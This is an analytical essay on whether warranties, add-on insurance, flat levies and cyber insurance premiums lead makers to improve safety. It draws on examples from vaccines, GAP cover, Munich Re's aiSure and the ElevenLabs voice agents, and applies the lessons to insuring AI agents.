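Regulators have led Tesla to change FSD itself. In 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about 54,000 vehicles to remove a feature that let cars roll slowly through stop signs. A 2023 recall of about 363,000 vehicles dealt with how the software behaved at junctions and when speed limits changed. Recamara reports that in March 2026 NHTSA moved on to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million Teslas, the stage before it can seek a recall. In the stop-sign case, Tesla learned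 exactly which behaviour to remove. Tesla doesn't receive owners' insurance bills, and a change in a bill from $42 to $40 wouldn't show which behaviour to fix.

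## Insurance built into a product's price

A customer who gets cover with a product may not notice who pays for failures. The maker may promise to pay with its own money, as in an ordinary warranty. An insurer may provide cover that the seller adds at the checkout. Or a government may collect a flat levy on every unit and compensate victims from a fund. If each arrangement added 3.1 cents to the price of an AI agent's task, the customer would see no difference, but the maker, the insurer or the fund would pay for a fault, depending on the arrangement.

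The table uses the agent from the earlier example, which completes 1,000,000 tasks a month and causes ten claims of $2,000 each.

| Arrangement | Claims double to 20 a month | Claims halve to 5 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's own warranty | The builder pays $20,000 more | The builder saves $10,000 |
| Insurer's cover, added at sale | The insurer pays $20,000 more until it raises its price | The insurer keeps $10,000 until it cuts its price |
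| Flat levy | The fund pays $20,000 more | The fund keeps $10,000 |

The half-cent check from the earlier example, which halves claims, is therefore worthwhile for a builder that gives its own warranty. It is never worthwhile for a builder charged a flat levy, and a builder covered by an insurer gains from it only if the insurer passes back enough of the saving.

### Why a maker would offer a warranty

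If customers knew how safe each product was, it would matter much less who paid for failures. An encyclopedia chapter on FindLaw defines a product's full price as its basic production cost plus safety spending and expected injury costs. A firm that bears its own losses adds up the last two as well. Informed customers compare full prices, so a maker gains by lowering its product's full price even if customers bear their own losses. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and prevents $100 of accident losses, so customers who understood this would willingly pay the extra $25. Most buyers of AI agents don't know how often the agent fails, but they may learn something about it from a warranty.

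The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that a warranty can signal reliability because it costs less to a maker whose product seldom fails. In the earlier example, the safe builder's agent causes 5 claims per million tasks and the risky builder's causes 15. At a million tasks a month, a full warranty would cost the safe builder $10,000 a month and the risky builder $30,000. If customers would pay 2 cents more per task for an agent with a warranty, either builder could add $20,000 a month in revenue by offering one. Only the safe builder would profit from doing so, and customers could therefore identify the safer agent without testing it. If customers would pay 4 cents more, both builders would profit from offering a warranty, so customers couldn't use it to tell which agent was safer.

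Sanford Grossman took the argument further in 1981, arguing that if customers can easily prove a failure, the makers of the best products will offer full warranties. Other makers then have to follow to avoid looking worse. Openness about safety data could spread among developers in the same way. But customers often can't prove what caused an AI agent's failure. A start-up close to bankruptcy can also promise a generous warranty that it will never have to honour.

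The legal scholar George Priest disagreed with the signalling account, arguing in 1981 that warranties assign each loss to whoever can prevent it or insure against it most cheaply. A washing machine's warranty covers the motor, which the maker designed, but typically excludes use in a laundrette, where the owner decides how heavily to use the machine. Under a similar warranty for a refund agent, the builder would pay if the agent misread the refund policy, and the deployer would pay if it set the refund limit too high. If Priest is right, a narrow warranty may only mean that customers control most of the causes of failure.

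Sellers don't always choose the terms that would make them invest most in safety. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) models a seller whose customers differ in how often they have accidents. The seller sets its terms to win over the customers who are least sure about buying. If those customers are the accident-prone ones, the seller accepts liability and invests efficiently in safety. If the accident-prone customers are instead the keenest to buy, the less certain, low-risk customers don't want to pay for other people's accidents, so the seller disclaims liability and spends too little on safety. AI agents may fit the second case, since a bank that lets an agent move money has more to gain, and more to lose, than a firm that uses one to summarize memos. Low liability caps in AI contracts are consistent with this, though sellers have simpler reasons to limit what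 they owe.

### Whether longer warranties go with better products

In 1985, Joshua Wiener found that US motor vehicles and household appliances with better warranties tended to be more reliable. This fits the signalling account, but Priest's theory can explain it too, because a maker that can prevent failures cheaply will do so and agree to pay for those that remain.

A maker with a bad record can also offer a long warranty. In 1998, when its cars had a poor reputation, Hyundai began offering US customers a ten-year warranty on engines and transmissions. Customers would have been wrong to take the warranty as proof of existing quality, but it gave Hyundai a strong financial reason to improve. By 2004 the company ranked near the top of J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality. Hyundai was also investing in quality for other reasons, so the warranty doesn't explain all of the improvement.

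Aircraft engines provide closer evidence on per-use charges. Some airlines pay the engine maker for each repair, while others pay a fixed rate for every hour flown and the maker covers repairs. Guajardo, Cohen, Kim and Netessine (2012) compared both contracts at one large manufacturer and estimated that engines were 25% to 40% more reliable under the hourly rate, after accounting for airlines' choice of contract. The improvement seems to have come from more frequent and more careful maintenance rather than new designs.

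The manufacturer benefited from better engines even if the hourly rate stayed the same, because it kept whatever it saved on repairs. A flat charge per AI task could work the same way if the builder collected it and paid the claims. The builder would have the full incentive to reduce claims from the first day, without an insurer having to measure the improvement. It would also need enough money to survive a year of high claims, which is the risk that companies usually buy insurance to cover.

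### Cover added at the sale

When an insurer provides the cover and a retailer sells it, the price may have little to do with the risk. British car dealers sell guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which covers the difference between what a car cost and what it is now worth. In 2022, insurers paid out 7% of premiums in claims on GAP policies sold on their own, according to *General insurance value measures data 2025* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK insurers' treatment of customers. Matt Scott of *Insurance Times* puts the figure at 4% for policies sold as add-ons. InsuranceNewsNet's *FCA Calls on Insurers to Take Action* reports that some insurers paid car dealers and other sellers up to 70% of the premium in commission.

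The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2023* gives a 6% payout for some distribution chains. If a £300 policy had that payout and a 70% commission, the dealer would receive £210, claims would take £18, and the insurer would have £72 for expenses and profit. If a safer car halved the claims, the insurer would save £9, or 3% of the price. Cutting the commission to 65% would free £15. Even a car that never led to a claim would cost only 6% less to cover. A dealer also has reason to prefer the insurer that pays the highest commission, whatever the customer pays.

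The same proportions would ruin the safety signal from AI cover. If an agent's expected losses were 2 cents per task, insuring it would cost 33 cents. An AI developer that sold the cover at its own checkout would collect 23 cents of that as commission, while halving the failures would save the insurer 1 cent. The developer would therefore earn far more by selling cover to worried customers than by reducing failures.

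Regulation changed the GAP market more than competition had. In September 2023 the FCA told GAP providers to address its concerns, and firms that couldn't show fair value agreed to stop selling until they could. Payouts on stand-alone policies rose to 22% of premiums in 2023 and 104% in 2024, then fell to 53% in 2025. The 2024 figure was high because sales collapsed while claims on older policies continued. The FCA warns that even the 2025 figure may not represent the product's normal value.

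GAP insurance was an extreme case. In 2025 the payout for other retail products ranged from 17% for wedding cover to 68% for healthcare cash plans. Gadget insurance is probably a better comparison for technology cover. In 2025 its claims costs fell by 12% and the number of policies fell by 5%, but total premiums rose by 3%. Claims costs per policy therefore fell by about 7%, but customers paid about 8% more per policy. One year of data can't show how insurers respond to lower claims costs in the long run.

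### The US vaccine tax

The closest working example of a flat levy is the US tax on childhood vaccines. Lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s made vaccines a less attractive business and threatened to cause shortages. In 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation programme, which people with an alleged vaccine injury must use before they can sue. Manufacturers pay 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, or $2.25 for a dose against measles, mumps and rubella (HRSA, *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*). They pay the same rate however many claims their vaccines cause.

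Congress originally tried to match the tax to the risk. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4131* (2010) records the earlier rates, which Congress replaced in August 1997.

| Vaccine | Earlier tax per dose | Tax since 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.06 | $1.50 |

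By July 1997, DTP accounted for 73% of the programme's 5,169 claims, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. Vaccines against only diphtheria, tetanus or both accounted for 1%. The new rates halved the tax on DTP and raised the tax on the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine 25-fold, although neither vaccine had changed.

The earlier rates had varied by disease but were no lower for safer designs. DTaP, a newer pertussis vaccine with milder side effects, carried the same $4.56 tax as DTP. The live oral polio vaccine can very rarely cause paralysis, which the injected vaccine can't do because it contains only inactivated virus, yet both carried a 29-cent tax. One bill in Congress would have charged 1 cent for the inactivated vaccine and 10 cents for the live one, according to a report at the time in the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter.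 The vaccine maker Merck also wanted a tax that reflected differences in side effects.

Congress abandoned risk-based rates because new vaccines, combined vaccines and changes to the vaccination schedule made the relative risks too hard to calculate. A fund that set a separate levy for each AI model would have the same difficulty, and AI models change much faster than vaccines.

The tax played no part in doctors' switch to the injected polio vaccine. Thompson, Orenstein and Hinman, in *Performance of the United States Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, attribute the end of paralysis from the oral vaccine to a change in US vaccine policy. They also show that the compensation fund benefits when the tax exceeds the cost of injuries. From 2012 to 2018, the fund received about $324 million a year and spent about $252 million. Its balance passed $3.8 billion, and the tax rate stayed at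 75 cents.

The programme's claim files did produce some safety information. Reviewers noticed a growing number of shoulder injuries, which occur when someone accidentally injects a vaccine into the tissue beneath the shoulder muscle. They published the cases, and the programme has tried to publicise the problem. In 1996 an advisory committee proposed a further 5 cents per vaccine component for safety research, but Congress never added it. Congress mainly wanted to keep manufacturers in the market, and Thompson and colleagues think it succeeded, so it would be unfair to call the tax a failed safety incentive.

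### How liability costs looked to designers

A maker that bears the cost of failures still has to turn that cost into a decision about the product. George Eads and Peter Reuter studied this step in RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), interviewing product safety officials at major manufacturers. They found that product liability influenced design more than any other outside pressure, but gave designers little guidance. Morrow's *Technology Issues and Product Liability* (1994) summarizes the problem as engineers learning that they had to make safe products, but not how to do it or how safe the products had to be.

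Court decisions made the guidance worse. Morrow notes that a company could lose a lawsuit over a product that met the industry standards of its day. Good design records help engineers find and fix faults, but they also had to worry that a plaintiff would use those records against them. AI developers that keep detailed logs for an insurer take a similar risk.

Later evidence partly supports Eads and Reuter. In *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (1993), Garber found that liability encouraged medical device makers to invest in safer designs, so the pressure was clear enough to have some effect. But it also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998) calls the US system "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism".

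Risk managers and chief executives, neither of whom design the products, disagreed about how much liability mattered. The National Academies describe a 1987 survey in which companies' risk managers said that it had a fairly insignificant effect on business. A year later, the organization that ran it surveyed 500 chief executives and reached the opposite conclusion. Risk managers buy the insurance, so their answer suggests that its cost was tolerable, while chief executives may have been thinking of the rare lawsuit that could ruin a company.

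Accident statistics show little effect of product liability on safety. In research that Polinsky and Shavell review, Priest found no discernible change in US accident rates from the rapid growth of product liability in the 1970s and 1980s. His categories included many accidents that had nothing to do with faulty products, so he could have missed a small improvement. Studies of particular industries avoid some of this problem. Light aircraft makers' liability and legal costs rose about ninefold, but researchers could not link any fall in the rate of fatal accidents to the increase.

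These results are consistent with designers not knowing what to change, but they don't prove it. Customers and regulators may already have pushed makers to take worthwhile precautions. Polinsky and Shavell expect those pressures to be strongest for products that sell widely, because journalists and regulators watch them more closely. By that reasoning, an insurance charge would add less pressure on a famous model developer than on a little-known agent builder.

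### ElevenLabs' insured voice agents

The most prominent AI product with built-in cover comes from ElevenLabs, whose voice agents handle customer support, sales and scheduling for other companies. In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 certification. AIUC issued the policy with backing from traditional insurers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). It covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (facts the agent invents). Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* adds that the cover applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. ElevenLabs therefore seems to be the buyer, and its customers probably pay for the cover only through the product's price.

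This arrangement is promising as a safety signal because the company that builds the agent also holds the policy. But the signal depends on whether the premium changes with the agent's record. Neither ElevenLabs nor AIUC appears to have published the premium or explained how it would change after a good or bad year.

ElevenLabs says that before its agents were insured, they went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, modelled on documented AI failures, and that the results confirmed the agents' robustness. An even split would give about 417 tests per category. By the rule of three, an agent that passed all 417 could still fail up to 1 in 139 such cases. Because the tests cover hard cases, an insurer would have to guess how much lower the failure rate is on ordinary calls. ElevenLabs' product powers more than three million voice agents (ElevenLabs (2026)), so even rare failures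 matter.

No public account describes a change that ElevenLabs made to its agents because of the insurance. AIUC's help with closing gaps before certification may well have led to some changes. If so, ElevenLabs made them to pass the tests and get the cover, not in response to a premium that rose or fell with use.

### Munich Re's performance guarantees

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI performance since 2018. Under its aiSure product, an AI provider guarantees its customer a certain level of performance, and Munich Re sells the provider insurance against the cost of missing it, according to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023).

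Providers buy aiSure partly for the reason Spence described. Customers who doubt an AI product often insist on long trials, and Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents the guarantee as a way to reassure them. A customer doesn't have to trust a start-up's finances or its opinion of its own model, because a large reinsurer has examined the model and agreed to pay under the guarantee.

Munich Re assesses each provider before offering cover. Superscript's *AI & machine learning insurance* describes a questionnaire and about three calls with the provider's technical team. According to Emerj, Munich Re evaluates how the provider built and tested the model, then estimates how much its performance is likely to vary. The two sides then agree on a target for that model. One example from the podcast Data Science Conversations is a 99.9% guarantee for a system that prevents credit card fraud.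 Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that another insurer, Mosaic, now sells such cover, up to 15 million euros or dollars, to AI developers and vendors.

A target creates an uneven incentive. Suppose a builder guarantees that its agent will handle at least 99% of 10,000 refunds a month correctly, and promises $100 for each mistake beyond the first 100. If mistakes are independent, the expected payments are:

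| Agent's true accuracy | Expected mistakes a month | Expected payment a month |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 200 | $10,000 |
| 98.9% | 110 | about $1,100 |
| 99.1% | 90 | about $70 |
| 99.5% | 50 | almost nothing |

A premium based on these payments would strongly reward a builder for reaching the target but barely reward it for then halving its remaining mistakes. The builder could promise 99.5% to win customers with a stricter guarantee, so competition might keep raising the target. The Royal Gazette quotes Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, as saying that each threshold depends on the model and on what the provider has promised its customer.

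This design avoids much of the vagueness that Eads and Reuter found. The provider knows which measure it must improve and can track it daily, without waiting for a court ruling. But accuracy is only part of safety. A fraud detector can catch more fraud by blocking more honest payments, unless the guarantee also limits false alarms. Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent, low-cost errors, which leaves out the rare disasters that worry other insurers most.

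A provider can also miss its target without making its model any worse. The Casualty Actuarial Society slides warn that the data a model meets in use may drift from its training data. Data Science Conversations mentions house valuation systems that lost over $300 million because they failed to adjust when prices fell. A higher premium after such a loss would give the provider a reason to retrain the model, if the provider could distinguish its own model's error from a market change that nobody expected.

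Insurance also weakens the warranty's incentive. If Munich Re reimburses everything, a builder whose accuracy slips from 98.9% to 98% pays none of the extra $8,900 a month until the policy is renewed. If the builder had to cover 20% of each payment itself, the slip would immediately cost it $1,780 a month.

Munich Re doesn't appear to have published its premiums or an example of a provider that improved a model to get a lower premium. The clearest effect on the product is a restriction on its use. Michael Berger of Munich Re told Emerj that the reinsurer and the provider work out together where a model performs reliably, and that the guarantee applies only there.

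## Cyber insurance: whether premiums improved security

Cyber insurance pays for losses when hackers break into a company's computers or its systems fail. It is probably the existing type of insurance most similar to cover for AI agents, because in both the technology changes quickly, loss data is scarce, and policyholders depend on software that other companies wrote. Insurers have sold it since 1997, long enough to ask whether lower premiums for well-protected companies led companies to improve their security.

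### How insurers built the premium

US insurers that sell in the regulated market must file their rates with the states. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, examined 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. (Sasha Romanosky is also one of Trout's co-authors on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.)

The simplest schedules charged every small business the same premium, so a business couldn't reduce it by improving its security. One insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. With a 35% loading, as in the earlier AI example, the premium was $153.

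Other schedules started from a base rate that rose with the buyer's revenue or assets, then multiplied it by several factors. The table applies some of the factors from slides by Romanosky and colleagues to a hospital with $200 million in assets that wants $5 million of cover. The factors may come from different insurers, so the total is only an illustration.

| Step | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
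| Base rate for the hospital's assets | | $7,000 |
| $5 million limit instead of $1 million | × 2.987 | $20,909 |
| Healthcare | × 1.20 | $25,091 |
| Best answers on security policy | × 0.80 | $20,073 |
| *or* worst answers on security policy | × 1.20 | $30,109 |

A hospital with the worst security answers pays about $10,000, or 50%, more than one with the best. Sector has a slightly smaller effect, with factors ranging from 0.85 for accountants and builders to 1.20 for healthcare and universities. Company size matters far more, since the base rate rises ninefold from the smallest companies to the largest.

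On paper, security could greatly affect what some buyers paid for cyber insurance. One Californian insurer's formula had separate factors for security infrastructure, governance and payment card controls. If each factor ranged from 0.80 to 1.20, a buyer with the worst answers would pay 3.4 times as much as one with the best.

But the two questions behind the 0.80 ask only whether the company has a written security policy and reviews it every year. The hospital could save $10,000 by hiring a consultant to write the policy, without changing anything on its computers. Many insurers set prices without asking even that much. In a summary for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Romanosky says that many filings used flat rates, others used revenue, assets and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones used security answers.

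The insurers admitted in their filings to regulators that they had little information to base their rates on. One said it had set its rates "by analyzing the rates of the main competitors", which Romanosky and colleagues summarize as "We're using someone else's guess." Others borrowed figures from professional liability insurance or from insurance for people who manage pension funds. The filings leave out policies sold outside the regulated market, where insurers don't have to file rates, so some companies' premiums may have depended more on their security.

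### Why discounts did not spread good security

Security discounts are as old as cyber insurance. According to getAbstract's summary of Wolff's book *Cyberinsurance Policy*, AIG's first policy, in 1997, started at $2,500 a year and gave companies with a security certificate 25% off, or $625 at the minimum premium.

The US government hoped that discounts on cyber insurance would achieve much of what regulation would. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a plan in which insurers would use their claims to find out which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass. Seven years later, the Washington think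 tank FDD (2019) was still writing that insurers would need to offer lower premiums for reducing risk. It estimated that 15% of US companies had cyber cover, so discounts could not influence the other 85%.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers never identified best practices and spread them through discounts, and that most still price cover by revenue and sector. The filings suggest this is slightly too strong, because some insurers did offer security discounts. But a discount for having a written security policy gives a company little reason to fix its network.

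Part of the problem was missing data. US states required companies to report breaches of personal information, but not most other attacks, and companies that feared lawsuits or bad publicity didn't disclose those. Attackers also changed their methods as defences improved, so even a complete record of last year's attacks might not predict this year's. In 2022, a decade after the meeting, Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical industries to report attacks to the government.

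Insurers also struggled to measure a customer's security. They relied on long questionnaires, which can't show whether a company that encrypts its data does so properly, or whether a company with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone) has left it off some old accounts. Better assessments existed, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep the process simple. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor that required only a questionnaire.

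Insurers may not have recovered the cost of inspecting customers anyway. They pass about half of all cyber premiums to reinsurers, according to Trout and colleagues. If the reinsurers also pay half of the claims, an insurer that prevents $1,500 of claims by spending $1,000 on an inspection saves only $750 in claims.

Insurers might still have learned from their own claims which safeguards worked, but lawyers often made this harder. After a breach, the insurer typically supplies a lawyer, who oversees the technical investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want investigators to record or share which safeguards were in place, because people suing the company could use the information. In those cases, the claim file shows what the breach cost but not whether multi-factor authentication was on.

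Trout concedes this point and adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the breached company, which then can't learn what to repair. In the anaesthetists' Closed Claims Project, by contrast, insurers opened their files so that analysts could find out what had gone wrong. Trout thinks the withholding of cyber findings can be fixed only by changes in the law, such as disclosure rules that make it harder for companies to hide incidents.

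### After the ransomware losses

Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files until the victim pays, and they often steal data as well. Insurers didn't foresee how fast these attacks would grow. Schwarcz and Wolff write that claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and that insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Premiums in the regulated US market reached $4.6 billion in 2021, more than double the 2019 total, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023), though some of that growth came from new customers. Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, which few people foresaw, but that can't be the whole explanation if claims were already jumping in 2019.

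Insurers also became stricter about whom they would cover. They came to agree on a few minimum safeguards, mainly multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, and a company without them could struggle to get cover. They narrowed what their policies covered too. In 2021 AXA announced that it would stop selling new policies in France that reimbursed ransom payments, after officials complained that such policies funded criminals.

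Many insurers now also scan customers' systems from outside throughout the year and tell customers which weaknesses to fix. A scan takes minutes and doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. CSIS says the cyber market matured without developing the infrastructure to verify customers' security. Scans are a partial exception, since they can find an open port but generally not an old account without multi-factor authentication.

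Premiums and requirements rose together, so it is hard to tell which changed companies' behaviour. For example, a company might pay $25,000 a year for insurance. A new safeguard would cost it $10,000 a year and prevent $3,000 of uninsured losses.

| What the insurer does | Company's yearly gain from the safeguard | Worth $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 25% off a $25,000 premium | $3,000 + $6,250 = $9,250 | No |
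| Doubles the premium and gives 25% off | $3,000 + $12,500 = $15,500 | Yes |
| Doubles the premium and gives 10% off | $3,000 + $5,000 = $8,000 | No |
| Refuses cover without the safeguard | $3,000 + $20,000 = $23,000 | Yes |

(The last row assumes that cover is worth $20,000 a year more to the company than it costs, perhaps because its own customers insist on it.)

A percentage discount is worth more when premiums are high, so the price increases alone could have persuaded some companies to add safeguards. But a company that is refused cover loses the cover's whole value, not just a fraction of the premium. It also learns which safeguard it needs, which it wouldn't learn from a premium that doubled along with everyone else's.

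The history also suggests that multi-factor authentication spread because of requirements rather than discounts. Discounts of 25% had existed since 1997 without making it normal. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making it standard, but that date seems too early. Trout and colleagues say that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements sooner, insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and softened the ransomware surge. They come close to admitting that discounts in a competitive market had not been enough.

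But a requirement gives a company no reason to do more than the minimum, and it works only while most insurers insist on it. If one insurer refuses to cover a company that lacks the safeguard, the company can switch to a competitor that will. Insurers could be strict when cover was scarce, but by 2025 the broker Aon was calling the market "buyer-friendly", in a report that Trout cites. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and industry bodies to hold insurers to minimum standards when buyers have the advantage, because individual insurers then have a reason to relax them.

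### Evidence that insured companies became safer

In reply to the sceptics, Trout and colleagues cite insurers' discounts, differences between insurers' results, and a comparison from Germany.

The discounts reach 25% for companies with excellent security, including multi-factor authentication and reliable backups. Trout and colleagues cite Romanosky's study, as well as a paper on auditing such discounts and an announcement by the insurer Coalition that it gives credits to customers who pay a specialist to watch for attacks. These sources show that insurers offer discounts, but not that any company improved its security to get one. On the typical premium of $10,000 to $25,000 in Romanosky's study, a 25% discount is worth $2,500 to $6,250 a year. That might pay for better backups at a small company, but not for a security engineer.

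Trout and colleagues compared the 20 biggest US cyber insurance groups and found that the gap in loss ratios between the highest and lowest quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They take the wider gap as a sign that insurers with better underwriting and loss control had fewer and smaller claims when ransomware surged.

Luck could produce much of this gap, because the insurers were grouped by the same loss ratios that were then compared. Suppose all 20 insurers were equally good and their loss ratios differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The best five and the worst five would still differ by about 53 points on average. That much random variation is plausible for the smaller insurers, since a single $10 million claim adds 20 points to the loss ratio of an insurer with $50 million in premiums.

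The gap could also have widened in 2020 without any difference in skill. If claims rose by 40% at every insurer while premiums stayed the same, every loss ratio would rise by 40%, and so would the gap, from 53 points to 74. Trout also reports that the insurers with the worst results in 2015 to 2017 typically recovered within a year or two. They could have fixed bad underwriting in that time, but their results would also have improved if they had just been unlucky.

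The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers did well every year. Trout and colleagues name two, Beazley and Corvus, which have low loss ratios and give customers a lot of help with security. Even a lasting advantage could have causes other than better security. An insurer that averages $50 in claims per customer has a loss ratio of 50% if it charges each customer $100 and 40% if it charges $125. It can also turn away risky applicants, which lowers its claims without making anyone's computers safer. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by Gallagher Re that better selection could reduce cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16%, and they count selection among the causes of the gap.

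In the German comparison, losses to companies with cyber insurance rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. The two figures probably don't measure the same losses. Trout and colleagues describe the source as a survey of German businesses, but the report they cite, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), says the 70% comes from insurance industry figures and the 250% from the economic impact of cyber crime. The insurance figures may leave out losses that policies don't cover, such as those from acts of war or terrorism, which Romanosky and colleagues list among the common exclusions. If the two figures were comparable, they would imply that insured companies lost about half as much as they would have if they had followed the general trend.

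Selection could also produce these numbers without any company improving its security. At the start, every company in the table lost €10,000 a year. Attacks then became much more expensive for companies with poor security.

| | Yearly loss after four years | Share of all companies | Share of insured companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well protected | €15,000 | 20% | 92% |
| Poorly protected | €40,000 | 80% | 8% |
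| Average, all companies | €35,000 (up 250%) | | |
| Average, insured companies | €17,000 (up 70%) | | |

Selection could explain the whole difference only if insurers were very good at picking companies or the companies that buy insurance were unusually careful. A mixture of selection and real improvement seems more likely. Insurers that refuse applicants without basic safeguards will cause both, because some applicants will add the safeguards and others will go without cover.

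Attackers' choice of victims further complicates the comparison between insured and uninsured companies. Michael Daum, who runs cyber claims at Allianz Commercial, says that attackers are moving from well-protected companies to weaker ones, and that the firms Allianz uses to respond to attacks work mostly for smaller and uninsured companies. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year on insured companies and 100 on uninsured ones. If the insured companies then stop half of theirs, and the criminals successfully attack 50 more uninsured companies instead, insured companies suffer a third as many successful attacks as uninsured ones, but the total is still 200.

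Allianz Commercial's claims are somewhat better evidence that its customers became more resilient. In the first half of 2025 it received about 300 claims, as many as a year earlier, but their average size fell by more than half. Daum credits customers' years of investment in detecting and stopping attacks early. An attack that ends in data theft and locked files can cost 1,000 times as much as one contained immediately, so faster detection could easily produce a drop that large. But this is only half a year of data from a company that sells the insurance, and the police disruption of two leading ransomware groups in early 2024 may also have contributed.

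A better test would follow the same companies before and after their insurer introduced a requirement, much as Jin and Vasserman followed drivers before and after monitoring ended. Since policies renew at different times of year, researchers could compare companies that had already faced the new requirement with similar ones that hadn't yet. Neither Trout and colleagues nor Schwarcz and Wolff cite a study like this.

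### Insurers as regulators

The argument about cyber insurance is part of a longer debate about whether insurers can act as private regulators. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, another legal scholar, argued that they can. Like a regulator, an insurer must work out which precautions are worthwhile and check whether people take them. It can do so through prices, inspections, safety codes, refusals to insure and refusals to pay. Once it has sold a policy, it also keeps the money it would have paid out for any accident it prevents.

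Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often fail to do this. According to Trout, critics point to insurers that underprice risk to win customers, fail to coordinate, or encourage box-ticking. Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting deductibles as regulation. A company that pays the first $100,000 of every loss is careful about that money because that part of the loss is uninsured. Trout thinks they have a point, but also that even small deductibles can change behaviour a good deal.

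In cyber insurance, deductibles and gaps in cover may matter more to security than premiums do. Trout and colleagues report that insurance pays only 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach. If a breach costs $1 million, the company bears $720,000, which is a much stronger reason to prevent it than a premium discount of a few thousand dollars. Because insured companies still bear most of the loss, insurance can't have made them very careless.

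Everyone in this debate agrees that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions. Trout expects insurers to have difficulty reducing harm from crime, for several reasons. Insurance can attract criminals, who know that an insured victim is more able to pay. A company that improves its own defences may only divert attackers to other targets. And liability insurers profit from anything that reduces their payouts, whether that is a safer customer or a better legal defence. In insurance against claims by employees, for example, Trout says insurers have coached employers more on how to avoid being sued than on how to treat staff well.

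By this reasoning, insurers may be better at preventing AI losses than their cyber record suggests, because an agent that misreads a refund policy isn't trying to get around safeguards as an attacker would. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents should in theory be easier to predict than attacks, but they think AI changes too fast for insurers to benefit, except in narrow uses with an established record.

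The two sides partly agree. Trout grants that insurers may be unable to price each AI company's technology, and would instead have them charge for activity and set conditions of cover. Schwarcz and Wolff grant that insurers required some safeguards, but doubt that insurers knew which safeguards worked or checked them properly. The cyber record mostly supports the sceptics on price. It gives some support to Ben-Shahar and Logue on conditions of cover, though insurers imposed the conditions widely only after heavy losses.

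### Whether software vendors changed their products

Even if premiums improved the security of the companies that paid them, many of the weaknesses were in software those companies had bought. The rating factors in Romanosky and colleagues' slides cover the policyholder's size, sector, data and controls, but not the security of its suppliers' software. The closest questions are about outside companies that run the policyholder's systems. Insurers ask whether the contract requires good security and whether the policyholder reviews the supplier's risk assessment, which rewards careful supervision rather than a safer product.

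Suppose a software vendor could spend $1 million on a redesign that would reduce expected losses by $300 a year for each of its 10,000 customers, or $3 million a year in total. If insurers based premiums on revenue and sector, the redesign would not lower the customers' premiums. Even if insurers passed on the full $300, a customer with a $25,000 premium would save about 1%, which is unlikely to decide which software it buys.

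Three large incidents show how little a software fault can affect premiums. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 both spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed but many customers had not patched. NotPetya alone cost insurers about $3 billion, according to Trout, but cyber premiums stayed stable until 2019. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports suggested premiums hardly rose. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers had priced such events well. But if the price already allows for a vendor's mistakes, customers won't see a higher premium when the vendor makes one.

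CrowdStrike changed how it released updates after the outage. Within days, it promised to release updates of the kind that caused the outage in stages, so that a faulty one would reach fewer computers. Insurers hadn't had time to reprice its customers' policies, so premiums can't have prompted the change. A public failure that angered thousands of customers at once was enough to prompt it.

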